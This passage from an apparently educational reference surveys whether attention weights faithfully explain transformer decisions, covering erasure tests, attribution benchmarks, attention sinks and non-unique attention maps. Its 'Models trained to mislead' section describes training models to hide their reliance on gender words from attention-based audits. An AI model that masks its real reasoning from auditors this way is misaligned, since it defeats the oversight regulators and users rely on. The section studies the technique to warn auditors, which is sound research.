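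That conclusion holds for the task, but it doesn't establish that the LSTM relied on the highlighted words. An LSTM can carry the information in "waste" to a neighbouring position and attend there. Its attention weight would then accurately show where it got the information, but would be useless to a network that sees only the neighbouring word. The frozen-weight test measures how informative the highlighted words are, rather than how faithful the weights are to the LSTM's reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that rival models exist for some tasks, and that this should concern anyone who wants attention to provide the one true, faithful explanation of a prediction.

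### Erasing the largest weights

A more modest claim is that attention weights rank the hidden states by their importance to the rest of the model. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this by setting chosen weights to zero, rescaling the others to sum to 1 and checking whether the model's decision changed. They intervened at the attention layer itself, so any mixing of information in the earlier layers could not count against attention. Their models sorted texts by topic or review rating into five or ten classes.

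In one design, the final layer attends to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Erasing the sentence with the largest weight had more effect than erasing a random one in the great majority of cases, so the weights contain some information about importance. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the decision. This is partly because documents repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

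Serrano and Smith therefore erased weights cumulatively, from the largest down, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few erasures. They compared the attention ranking with a ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight. For every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In several of the models that attend to individual words, the decision changed only after the weights for a large part of the text had been erased.

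Decisions changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, where each hidden state drew only on its word and two neighbours on either side, than with a recurrent one. They changed sooner still with no encoder, and in that case attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. These results fit the pattern in Jain and Wallace's correlations and suggest that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence for a decision over many positions. Serrano and Smith call attention a noisy predictor of importance, but they looked only at the final attention layer and did not test multi-head attention or self-attention.

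### Models trained to mislead

The experiments so far used models whose builders had no reason to hide anything, which an auditor can't assume. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues collected online biographies to study gender bias in occupation classifiers, and used attention to words such as "she" as evidence of bias. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) reused the biographies to test whether a model could rely on such words while giving them almost no attention.

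They added a penalty to the training loss:

R = −λ log(1 − αᵀm)

Here m is a list with a 1 for every forbidden word and a 0 for every other word, so αᵀm is the total attention on forbidden words. The penalty is zero when that total is zero and grows without limit as the total approaches 1.

Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks that a model could not do well without the forbidden words, so that high accuracy would show it still used them. In one task, the label was the gender of the person in a Wikipedia biography, assigned purely from the pronouns. BERT scored 72.8% without the pronouns and 100% with them, when it gave them 81% of the relevant attention, averaged over heads. After training with a penalty on attention to the pronouns, it gave them less than 0.001% and still scored 99.9%. The researchers had restricted BERT's attention so that pronouns and other words could not exchange information,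 and they penalised attention from the start marker, whose final hidden state determines the label. The method worked less well for the LSTM on a sentiment task where the review itself was forbidden. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 77% to 61%, while BERT's hardly changed.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the smaller models got around the penalty, neither of which can be seen from the attention weights alone. The LSTM copied information from the pronouns to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. When the researchers set its attention to the pronouns to exactly zero after training, it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. A model that could not copy information made the pronouns' vectors longer, so that they still had an effect when multiplied by a tiny weight.

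They also showed three graduate students the words that attention highlighted when models predicted whether someone was a physician or a surgeon. All the models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, and none when they saw manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary also hid the role of gender but scored 1.00, because it tended to put all its weight on one uninformative word. The sample is tiny, though the three students agreed almost perfectly.

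These results mean that a regulator can't accept a company's attention map as evidence that its model ignores gender, since the company may have trained the model to produce that map. They don't imply that ordinary training produces misleading weights.

### Tests with a known answer

Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients without knowing which words their models used. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by supplementing ordinary datasets with artificial examples in which invented tokens determined the label. The label depended on a single token in the simplest version, and in the harder ones on the order of two tokens or on one token that counted only if another was present.

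The trained models scored at least 99.7% on test texts containing the shortcut, while models trained without it scored 50%. The trained models must therefore have relied on the shortcut tokens, so a faithful method should rank those tokens highest. Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. They counted the top one or two tokens, depending on how many the shortcut contained.

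They tested gradient-based methods and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions on many versions of a text with words removed. They did not test attention, but their results matter for the attention debate because they show how unreliable the methods used to judge attention can be. For BERT, ranking tokens by the length of the gradient vector had a precision of 0.87 to 1.00. For an LSTM, the same method found only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave the reverse pattern, with perfect precision on single tokens for the LSTM and only 0.29 to 0.59 for BERT.

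Jain and Wallace's gradient measure is the same as gradient times input, apart from the sign and the fixed attention weights. On LSTMs, that method is good at finding single decisive words but less dependable when words matter in combination, where its precision ranged from 0.35 to 0.92. Some of the disagreement in their correlations may therefore come from errors in the gradient measure. We would learn very little from repeating their correlation test on BERT with the same measure.

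### From recurrent networks to transformers

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the papers in the debate. Most of the experiments in those papers used recurrent networks, and the survey lists Clark and colleagues' work on BERT as one of the few analyses of multi-head attention. It also distinguishes explanations of single decisions, which Jain and Wallace criticise, from "global" explanations of a whole model, which the syntactic heads support.

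The survey also suggests that the answer depends on the task. It cites Vashishth and colleagues, who found that when a recurrent model classifies a single text, its attention layer works much like a gate that scales each hidden state up or down. They found that this description does not fit self-attention, the kind transformers use. Jain and Wallace's numbers may therefore provide little evidence about BERT.

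Their diagnosis applies to transformers better than their numbers do. Each layer of a transformer mixes the hidden states that the next layer reads, so from the second layer on, a weight on the position of "waste" is a weight on a mixture. Serrano and Smith's comparison of encoders suggests that more mixing makes attention a worse guide to the input words. The claim that weights can hide what a model uses also applies to transformers, since Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated it on BERT.

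The shuffling test is harder to apply to a transformer, which has no single set of attention weights to shuffle. The closest experiment in the BERT research is by Kovaleva and colleagues, who made the attention weights equal in one head or one layer and usually saw little change in accuracy. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's own standard, if a head's weights can be made equal with little effect on accuracy, its attention map is a poor candidate for an explanation. But the pruning experiments showed that other heads can compensate for that head.

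*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that a newer language model's average attention weights did not show whether it had obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word. On prompts that push strongly towards the word, the model's average attention to the mention of it was 0.011 when it disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over all heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

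### Unique, faithful or useful

Much of the dispute comes from different ideas of what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace expect an explanation to be more or less unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that several explanations can be acceptable, at least if an explanation only has to be plausible. They concede that someone who wants to understand how inputs lead to outputs has reason to care about alternative explanations.

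Uniqueness seems too strict a requirement. If a review says both "boring" and "a waste of time", and either would have been enough for a negative label, an explanation that cites one of them is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace allow for this, though they would prefer a method that highlights both. Faithfulness is the more important requirement, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention doesn't show that the weights meet it. Their best evidence shows that informative words receive large weights, but the shuffling and erasure experiments show that a model's decision often does not depend on where its largest weights are.

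Attention can still be useful for explaining a particular model's predictions if users test it on that model. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and highlights the sentences that receive the most attention. The paper cites Wiegreffe and Pinter to defend this practice, and tests it by removing those sentences and checking whether the predictions change. This approach fits Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendation to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

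*Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when other methods already exist for measuring the importance of inputs. Unlike attention weights, those methods are designed to measure an input's effect on the output, but the planted shortcuts show that they need just as much testing.

### Testing attributions in large language models

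Most current tests check whether any method can identify the parts of a prompt that influenced a model's answer, with attention as only one of several components. Walker and Ewetz (2025) ran two such tests in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, using small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The first is a deletion test. They replaced the sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence markers one after another, starting with the sentence a method had rated most important, and tracked the probability of the original answer. If the ratings are faithful, the probability drops early, so the area under the probability curve is small. For the second test, they inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of multi-step arithmetic problems and checked whether each method gave its credit to the real sentences, as it should.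 The score, called coverage, is the share of real sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit.

The table shows results for Qwen 3 8B on the arithmetic problems. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between a blank input and the real one.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Coverage (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.204 | 0.582 |
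| Integrated gradients × attention | 0.223 | 0.406 |
| Removing one sentence at a time | 0.195 | 0.230 |

Multiplying integrated gradients by attention gave worse results on both tests and lowered coverage in all four models. A different method scored best on each test. Removing one sentence at a time has a built-in advantage in a deletion test, because the method and the test measure nearly the same thing. The results also vary between models. Integrated gradients reached a coverage of only 0.160 on Llama 3 8B.

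Walker and Ewetz attribute part of the poor performance to the way these methods handle reasoning. A chat model writes intermediate steps, and its answer may depend on a step more than on the prompt. Most methods count only the direct influence of the prompt on the answer. Suppose the answer draws 40% of its influence from prompt sentence 3 and 60% from an intermediate step, which itself draws equally on prompt sentences 1 and 2. Counting only direct influence gives sentence 3 all the credit. Walker and Ewetz pass the step's share back to its sources, which gives the three sentences 30%, 30% and 40%. For all steps at once, with the direct influences in a matrix A and the identity matrix I, the total influence is

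Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

This correction improved all 40 deletion scores on the arithmetic problems and 17 of the 20 coverage scores. When sentences were removed one at a time on Qwen 3 8B, coverage rose from 0.230 to 0.425. The best coverage for any method and model was still only 0.635. The method also sets negative influences to zero, so it cannot identify sentences that made the answer less likely.

Walker and Ewetz's known answer is less certain than a planted shortcut. They assume that a model relies about equally on every real sentence of a problem, whereas Bastings and colleagues confirmed that their models used the planted tokens. A low coverage score could mean that the method is wrong or that the model didn't use a sentence that wasn't needed to solve the problem.

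Deletion tests have a different weakness, which is that a prompt full of end-of-sequence markers is unlike normal text. ReAGent, one of the methods that Walker and Ewetz compared, tries to avoid this by replacing text with another model's predictions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes changing the model instead. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in randomly masked tokens, so masks already represent missing information during training.

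BERT also learned from masked text, but it can lose that advantage later. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME usually did better on BERT when they replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token. They suspect this is because fine-tuning never uses the mask token.

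## Why does a high attention weight not measure a token's contribution?

A large attention weight can have little effect because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and that vector may be very short. After a few layers, the position that receives the weight also holds information from many words besides its own. Researchers have proposed measures that correct for both problems, with partial success.

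### The length of the value vector

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the tokens' value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1.

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

An attention map would show a thick line to token A, although token B adds almost four times as much to the head's output.

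Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured such products in BERT. They included the learned matrix W_O, which transforms a head's output before the layer adds it to the hidden state. A token with hidden state x then supplies the vector

f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

where W_V and b_V produce the value vector. The head adds up α f(x) over all tokens, α being the attention weight, and Kobayashi and colleagues took the length of α f(x) as a token's contribution.

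In Clark and colleagues' study, separator tokens received more than half of all attention in BERT's middle layers. A later analysis of the same Wikipedia passages measured contribution by vector length and found that the separators contributed little. The more attention a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. (This measure is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.) Commas, full stops and the start marker showed the same pattern more weakly. The result supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion that a head attends to a separator when the head's usual function doesn't apply to the input.

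For all other tokens, weight and length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), and the lengths within a head typically varied by only about 22% around their average. A much larger weight on an ordinary word therefore usually means a larger contribution to that head's output. Very common words are a partial exception. BERT gives them shorter vectors, so an attention map overstates the contribution of words like "the" compared with rarer ones. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a German-to-English translation model, where the corrected measure matched source and target words more accurately than the weights did.

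Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and later layers may not use a long vector's direction.

### Mixing across layers

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much of the original word remains at its own position as BERT's layers mix in information from the others. They calculated how sensitive the hidden state eⱼ at position j is to a small change in each input word's vector xᵢ, and converted the results to shares that sum to 1:

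cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

They applied this to 408 sentence pairs with an average of 58 tokens. A position's own word had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, another word had a larger share than the position's own word at 30% of positions.

Even so, the hidden states still carry information about the original word. An equal share for each of 58 tokens would be less than 2%. Using a simple trained mapping, Brunner and colleagues could still identify the original word from the last layer's hidden states 93% of the time. It is reasonable to label a position with its word, but the label doesn't show what information a head takes from that position.

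Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, extended the method to individual heads. They compared each head's attention weights with the share contributed by each hidden state entering the head, and with the share contributed by each original word. For the hidden states, the correlation was above 0.85 in 90% of heads. For the original words, it was below 0.5 in most heads after only four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four. When they measured the contributions of the original words, the vertical and diagonal patterns that Kovaleva and colleagues had catalogued disappeared. Only the block pattern remained, and only in the first four layers.

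The high correlation inside a head is less informative than it looks, because the shares follow the weights almost by construction. If a head's output is the sum of α x W_V, its sensitivity to one hidden state x is mainly α W_V, which contains the weight but not the length of the value vector. The shares therefore can't be used to detect the problem that Kobayashi and colleagues found.

Pascual and colleagues concluded that BERT stores general context in the separators and that heads retrieve it from there, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues found that heads retrieve very little from them. Both findings can be right if the heads retrieve a small amount of general context, because shares that sum to 1 show where a head's output comes from but not how large that output is.

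### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for mixing using only the attention weights. Both of their methods begin by averaging the weights of all heads in a layer. To account for the residual connection, which carries each hidden state forward, they then give half of the total weight to the position itself:

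A = 0.5 × (average attention weights) + 0.5 × I

where I is the identity matrix. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices together, from the top layer down to the input. This treats each number as the proportion of information passed along a connection, multiplies the proportions along every path and adds up the paths that end at the same word.

Consider a text of two words and a model with two layers. In both layers, position 1 gives itself a weight of 0.2 and position 2 a weight of 0.8, which the correction changes to 0.6 and 0.4. In the first layer, position 2 has corrected weights of 0.3 for position 1 and 0.7 for itself. Rollout from position 1 at the top gives

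- word 1: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48
- word 2: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.52

The raw weights in the second layer favour position 2 by four to one, but after rollout the two words are almost equal.

Attention flow treats the same attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from the top position to each word. The narrowest pipe limits each path. The two paths to word 1 carry 0.6 and 0.3, a total of 0.9. The two paths to word 2 carry 0.4 each, a total of 0.8. Flow therefore ranks word 1 higher, while rollout ranks word 2 higher.

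Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They estimated each word's importance by replacing it with an unknown-word token and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer, a test they called blank-out. The table shows the average rank correlation between these importance scores and the attention from the start marker, whose final hidden state determines the prediction.

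| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Both corrections help a lot in the upper layers, but raw attention in layer 1 does almost as well as either correction does at the top. This fits the mixing explanation, since each position still holds only its own word when layer 1 computes its weights.

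Rollout and flow did much worse on a small version of BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with input gradients on 100 examples, and in the last layer the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They caution that both methods rest on many simplifying assumptions. Neither accounts for the value vectors or the feed-forward blocks. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that nothing justifies giving the residual connection exactly half the weight, and *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that Abnar and Zuidema did not test their methods on any benchmark that assigns importance independently of the model.

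### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes value zeroing, which measures how much position i draws on position j over a whole layer. The method sets j's value vector to zero in every head but leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same. It then runs the rest of the layer, including the residual connections and the feed-forward block, and compares i's new hidden state with the original. The score is the cosine distance between the two states, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. Because the method compares complete hidden states, it takes account of both the length and the direction of the value vector.

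One test used sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", BERT has to choose between "do" and "does" for a masked position, and the right choice depends on "pictures". Raw attention from the masked position was worse than random scores at identifying the deciding words. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure did much better, and value zeroing did best.

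A score that agrees with grammar is plausible but not necessarily faithful, so the researchers also compared the scores with blank-out. They used rollout to combine each score across layers. The table shows the scores' rank correlations with blank-out for BERT before and after fine-tuning on the task.

| Score | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weight | −0.10 | −0.07 |
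| Weight × vector length | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The same, with residual connection and rescaling | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Rollout of the plain attention weights scored 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's small model but only −0.10 in BERT, so its success did not carry over. Covering more of the layer doesn't guarantee a better score. A later version of the length measure, which includes the residual connection and the rescaling after it, did worse than the simple one.

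Value zeroing is the best of these methods, but a correlation of 0.31 is weak. This may be partly because most words in these sentences hardly affect the verb, so their order in the ranking is arbitrary. The comparison also somewhat favours value zeroing, because value zeroing and blank-out both remove one token at a time. Both give a word a low score if another word in the sentence supplies the same information.

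### Attention sinks

The most extreme cases of tokens that receive large attention weights but contribute little content occur in GPT-style models. Researchers discovered them while trying to reduce the memory that chat systems use in long conversations. These systems store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Keeping only those of the most recent tokens would save memory, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that models fail as soon as the very first tokens are dropped from storage.

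They measured this with perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens. The table shows their results for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on a book of 65,000 tokens.

| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
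| 4 line breaks and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, all heads above the bottom two layers attended heavily to the first token. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. Dropping the first tokens raised perplexity from about 10 to 3,360 in that model, but from 12 to 18 in Falcon. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping the original words, so the position of these tokens matters much more than their meaning.

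Xiao and colleagues argue that this happens because softmax forces a head to put its weight somewhere even when nothing is relevant, and the first token is convenient since every later position can attend to it. To test this, they trained small models with an extra learned token at the start of every text. These models needed only that token to remain stable, whereas ordinary ones needed several of the first tokens for the best results.

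Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, describe how a sink changes a head's output. In several language models they found that the first token's value vector was close to zero, and that setting it to exactly zero cost almost no performance. If the sink supplies nothing, the head's output is

(1 − α_sink) × Σ α̃ⱼ vⱼ

where α_sink is the weight on the sink and α̃ⱼ are the weights of the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. The factor 1 − α_sink works like a volume control. With a weight of 0.80 on the sink, the head's output is a fifth of what it would be without one.

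This helps to explain why removing the first tokens does so much damage. Without the sink, softmax rescales the remaining weights from a total of 0.20 to 1, and a head whose output was close to zero adds an output five times as large. The corrected measures, weight times length and value zeroing, miss this effect because they leave the attention weights unchanged. They therefore give a sink of this kind a contribution close to zero. The first token does contribute almost no information, but its key determines how strongly all the other tokens contribute.

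The bright first column in many attention maps therefore gives information about the head but little about the first word. Fu and colleagues use the average of 1 − α_sink to score how active each head is, and find that many heads score very low. This fits the pruning experiments, in which many heads were dispensable.

Some recent models have a separate mechanism for this purpose. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a gate like those of Voita and colleagues, but computes the gate separately for each token. Fu and colleagues report that neither design produces the usual sink at the first token. Qwen3-Next's attention maps therefore look cleaner, but they can mislead because they don't show the gate: a head may have a sharp, sensible-looking map yet contribute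 little because its gate is nearly closed.

### How GPT-2 forms its sink

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters, depends on three components.

Several components of GPT-2 together give the first position a very high attention score in most of the deeper layers. One is the query bias, a fixed vector that GPT-2 adds to every query whatever the text. Its dot product with a key raises or lowers the score for that key's position by the same amount for every position that attends to it. The other components determine which position gets the high score. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, and the first layer's feed-forward block turns the vector for the first position into one with extreme values in three entries. The matrix that produces the keys is aligned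 with the query bias in those same entries.

Ran-Milo and colleagues disabled or swapped each component while the model processed 300 short pieces of review text, mathematics and code. The table shows the average attention weight on the first position across the heads of eight layers, measured from the second half of each text.

| Change | Weight on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
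| Give the first place the second place's position vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of places 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the unprocessed position signals instead | 0.557 |
| Erase the first token's word vector | 0.561 |
| Zero the key matrix at the three extreme entries | 0.367 |
| Zero the key matrix at three random entries | 0.563 |

Two controls make this convincing. Erasing the word has no effect, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues' line-break test, and random damage of the same size to the key matrix has no effect either. But removing the query bias still leaves almost half the sink, so other components must also contribute.

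None of the three components is necessary for sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues point to some models that have sinks without query biases, some without feed-forward blocks and some without any position vectors. Training evidently produces sinks from whatever components are available, so a method that removes the sink from GPT-2 may fail on another model. The presence of sinks in such different models also suggests that they are useful. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite a proof that softmax attention needs them for certain computations, and research suggesting that they keep repeated attention from blending the positions too much. Their own experiments show how GPT-2 produces a sink but not why training favours one.

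### Changing the routing or the value

Researchers can test what a sink does by changing how much attention it receives or what it adds to the output. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) defines both interventions for image generators. The routing intervention subtracts 10 from every score for the sink before softmax, which makes the sink's weight about 22,000 times smaller relative to the other weights. The value intervention sets the sink's value vector to zero and leaves the weights unchanged.

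If an attention sink only controls how strongly other tokens contribute, setting its value vector to zero should change almost nothing, because that vector is already close to zero. Diverting attention away from the sink, however, should amplify the other tokens' contributions.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found some sinks that behave this way and others that do not in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They began with two artificial tasks. In one, a head had to output zero for some tokens and reproduce the others, and it learned a sink with a value vector close to zero. In the other, the model had to add information from one chosen token to every position. It learned to attend to that token from every position, but the token's value vector was as long as those of ordinary tokens. Both solutions produce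 the same vertical stripe in an attention map.

DINOv2, a large vision transformer, contained both kinds of sink. Most of the "do nothing" sinks were in its early and middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The "broadcast" sinks were in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to many positions. Fesser and colleagues intervened on sinks of each kind in pretrained models and measured how much the final hidden states of the patches changed.

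| Intervention | "Do nothing" sinks | "Broadcast" sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the sink's value from another image | Little change | Small change |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large change | Large change |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

The "broadcast" sinks do contribute something, but a value from another image works nearly as well, so most of what they contribute is not specific to the image. Fesser and colleagues also trained a vision transformer with gates like those in Qwen3-Next. The gates eliminated the "do nothing" sinks but raised the number of "broadcast" sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. If language models respond the same way, some of the stripes that remain in their attention maps after gates are added will still not be meaningful.

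Whether a sink counts as necessary also depends on what researchers measure. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3, which produces an image by removing noise in many steps. Its sinks are almost never at the first position, so Wu and Summa identified the most-attended position separately for each head and step. In a middle layer, this position received about 9.5% of all attention. Blocking it had no significant effect on how well the images matched 553 text prompts. However, suppressing sinks changed the appearance of the images about six times as much as blocking the same number of random positions.

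*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) altered a language model's hidden states instead of editing weights or values directly. In a GPT-style model, the first token can attend only to itself, so it carries no information about the rest of the prompt. The experiment let it attend to the whole prompt in a single layer. This weakened the first token's role as a sink, a token that draws a large share of attention, and later layers gave more attention to the words and image content of the prompt. Average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over step-by-step prompting alone. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the information a sink carries affects how later layers distribute their attention. But the change also altered the first token's keys in those layers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the token's content from the effect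 of its attention scores.

Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, found that the hidden states of some models change measurably two or three layers before a sink appears. After a layer had computed its attention, they edited how the hidden states vary across tokens and compared the results with those of random edits of the same size. The edits weakened later sinks slightly in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS. As in Ran-Milo and colleagues' comparison, an intervention that works on one model's sinks may not work on another's.

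## Can different attention patterns produce the same behaviour?

Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, its output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. With weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45, its output is 0.1 × 1 + 0.45 × 2, which is also 1. An attention map would show a thick line to the middle token in the first case and a faint one in the second, but the rest of the network receives the same number in both.

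Any weights of the form (p, 1 − 2p, p) give this output. The three weights have to satisfy only two equations, since they must sum to 1 and the weighted values must sum to the output. Each extra entry in the value vectors adds an equation. In the worked example near the start of this reference, three tokens had value vectors with two entries each, which gives three equations, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 are the only weights that solve them.

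### Texts longer than the value vectors

Brunner and colleagues applied this reasoning to transformers. In BERT, each head's value vectors have 64 entries, so there are at most 65 equations, including the one for the sum. A text of more than 65 tokens has more unknown weights than that. If the value vectors of n tokens are the rows of a matrix V with d columns, a change δ to one position's weights leaves the head's output exactly as it was when

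δV = 0 and Σ δᵢ = 0

The changes that satisfy both conditions form a space of at least n − d − 1 dimensions. For a 128-token text in BERT, that gives at least 63 independent ways to change each position's weights without affecting any later computation. Jain and Wallace's optimiser was even less constrained because it only had to preserve the final prediction.

Softmax weights must also be positive. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object that counting equations doesn't show that any of the alternatives meets this requirement. Brunner and colleagues had already answered this objection: softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step in any permitted direction keeps every weight positive. In the three-token example, the direction is (1, −2, 1), and starting from (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) we can follow it until the middle weight is almost zero.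 The available step can be tiny when some weights are already near zero, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token may have no noticeably different alternatives.

Brunner and colleagues suggest keeping only the part of the weights that affects the output, which they call effective attention. To get it, they subtract the component of the weights that V maps to zero. Both sets of weights in the three-token example have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). On Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia passages, effective attention is identical to raw attention up to 64 tokens, and the two become less correlated as the texts get longer. The large weights on separators in BERT's middle layers disappear in effective attention, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that separators contribute little there.

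Effective attention is hard to interpret because its weights can be negative and need not sum to 1 (those above sum to 0.6). Naim and Asher propose a version, efficient attention, whose weights do sum to 1. Contrary to their claim, these weights can still be negative. For the values 0, 1 and 2 and attention weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the efficient attention weights are about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. Both corrections are designed to depend only on the value vectors and the head's output, so they cannot show which of two very different attention maps with the same output the head used.

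### Could a head produce the alternative weights?

Brunner and colleagues start from the attention weights and don't consider how a head computes them. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that this computation limits which weights are possible. A head computes its scores by multiplying queries by keys, so if each key has 64 entries, the table of scores has a rank of at most 64. (The rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others.) An alternative attention map may require a table of higher rank, which no queries and keys of that size can produce.

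To see how often this happens, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on film reviews and built 1,000 alternative maps for each of a sample of reviews with 66 to 128 tokens. Every alternative they report needed a rank above the limit. But they built the maps from random combinations of permitted changes, and a random map nearly always has the highest possible rank. Alternatives that the head could produce may exist but be too rare to appear in such a sample. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues thought, but still not reliably unique.

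One study found that a transformer can have unique attention weights without becoming less accurate. Giving each head 512-entry value vectors made the weights unique for film reviews of up to about 380 tokens. With 64-entry keys, this model classified 87.7% of reviews correctly, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary design, though it also had more parameters.

The rank objection resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's criticism of Jain and Wallace, that alternative weights mean little if no model would compute them. Comparing complete models is one way to answer this objection, because each model computes its own weights.

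### Balanced brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues, makes this comparison on a task with a known solution. The models learn to continue sequences of several types of brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. For example, "[ ]" is valid but "( [ ) ]" is not. The valid sequences form a Dyck language, whose nesting resembles that of clauses in a sentence or blocks in a computer program. After "( [ ]", the next token can be any opening bracket or ")", but not "]".

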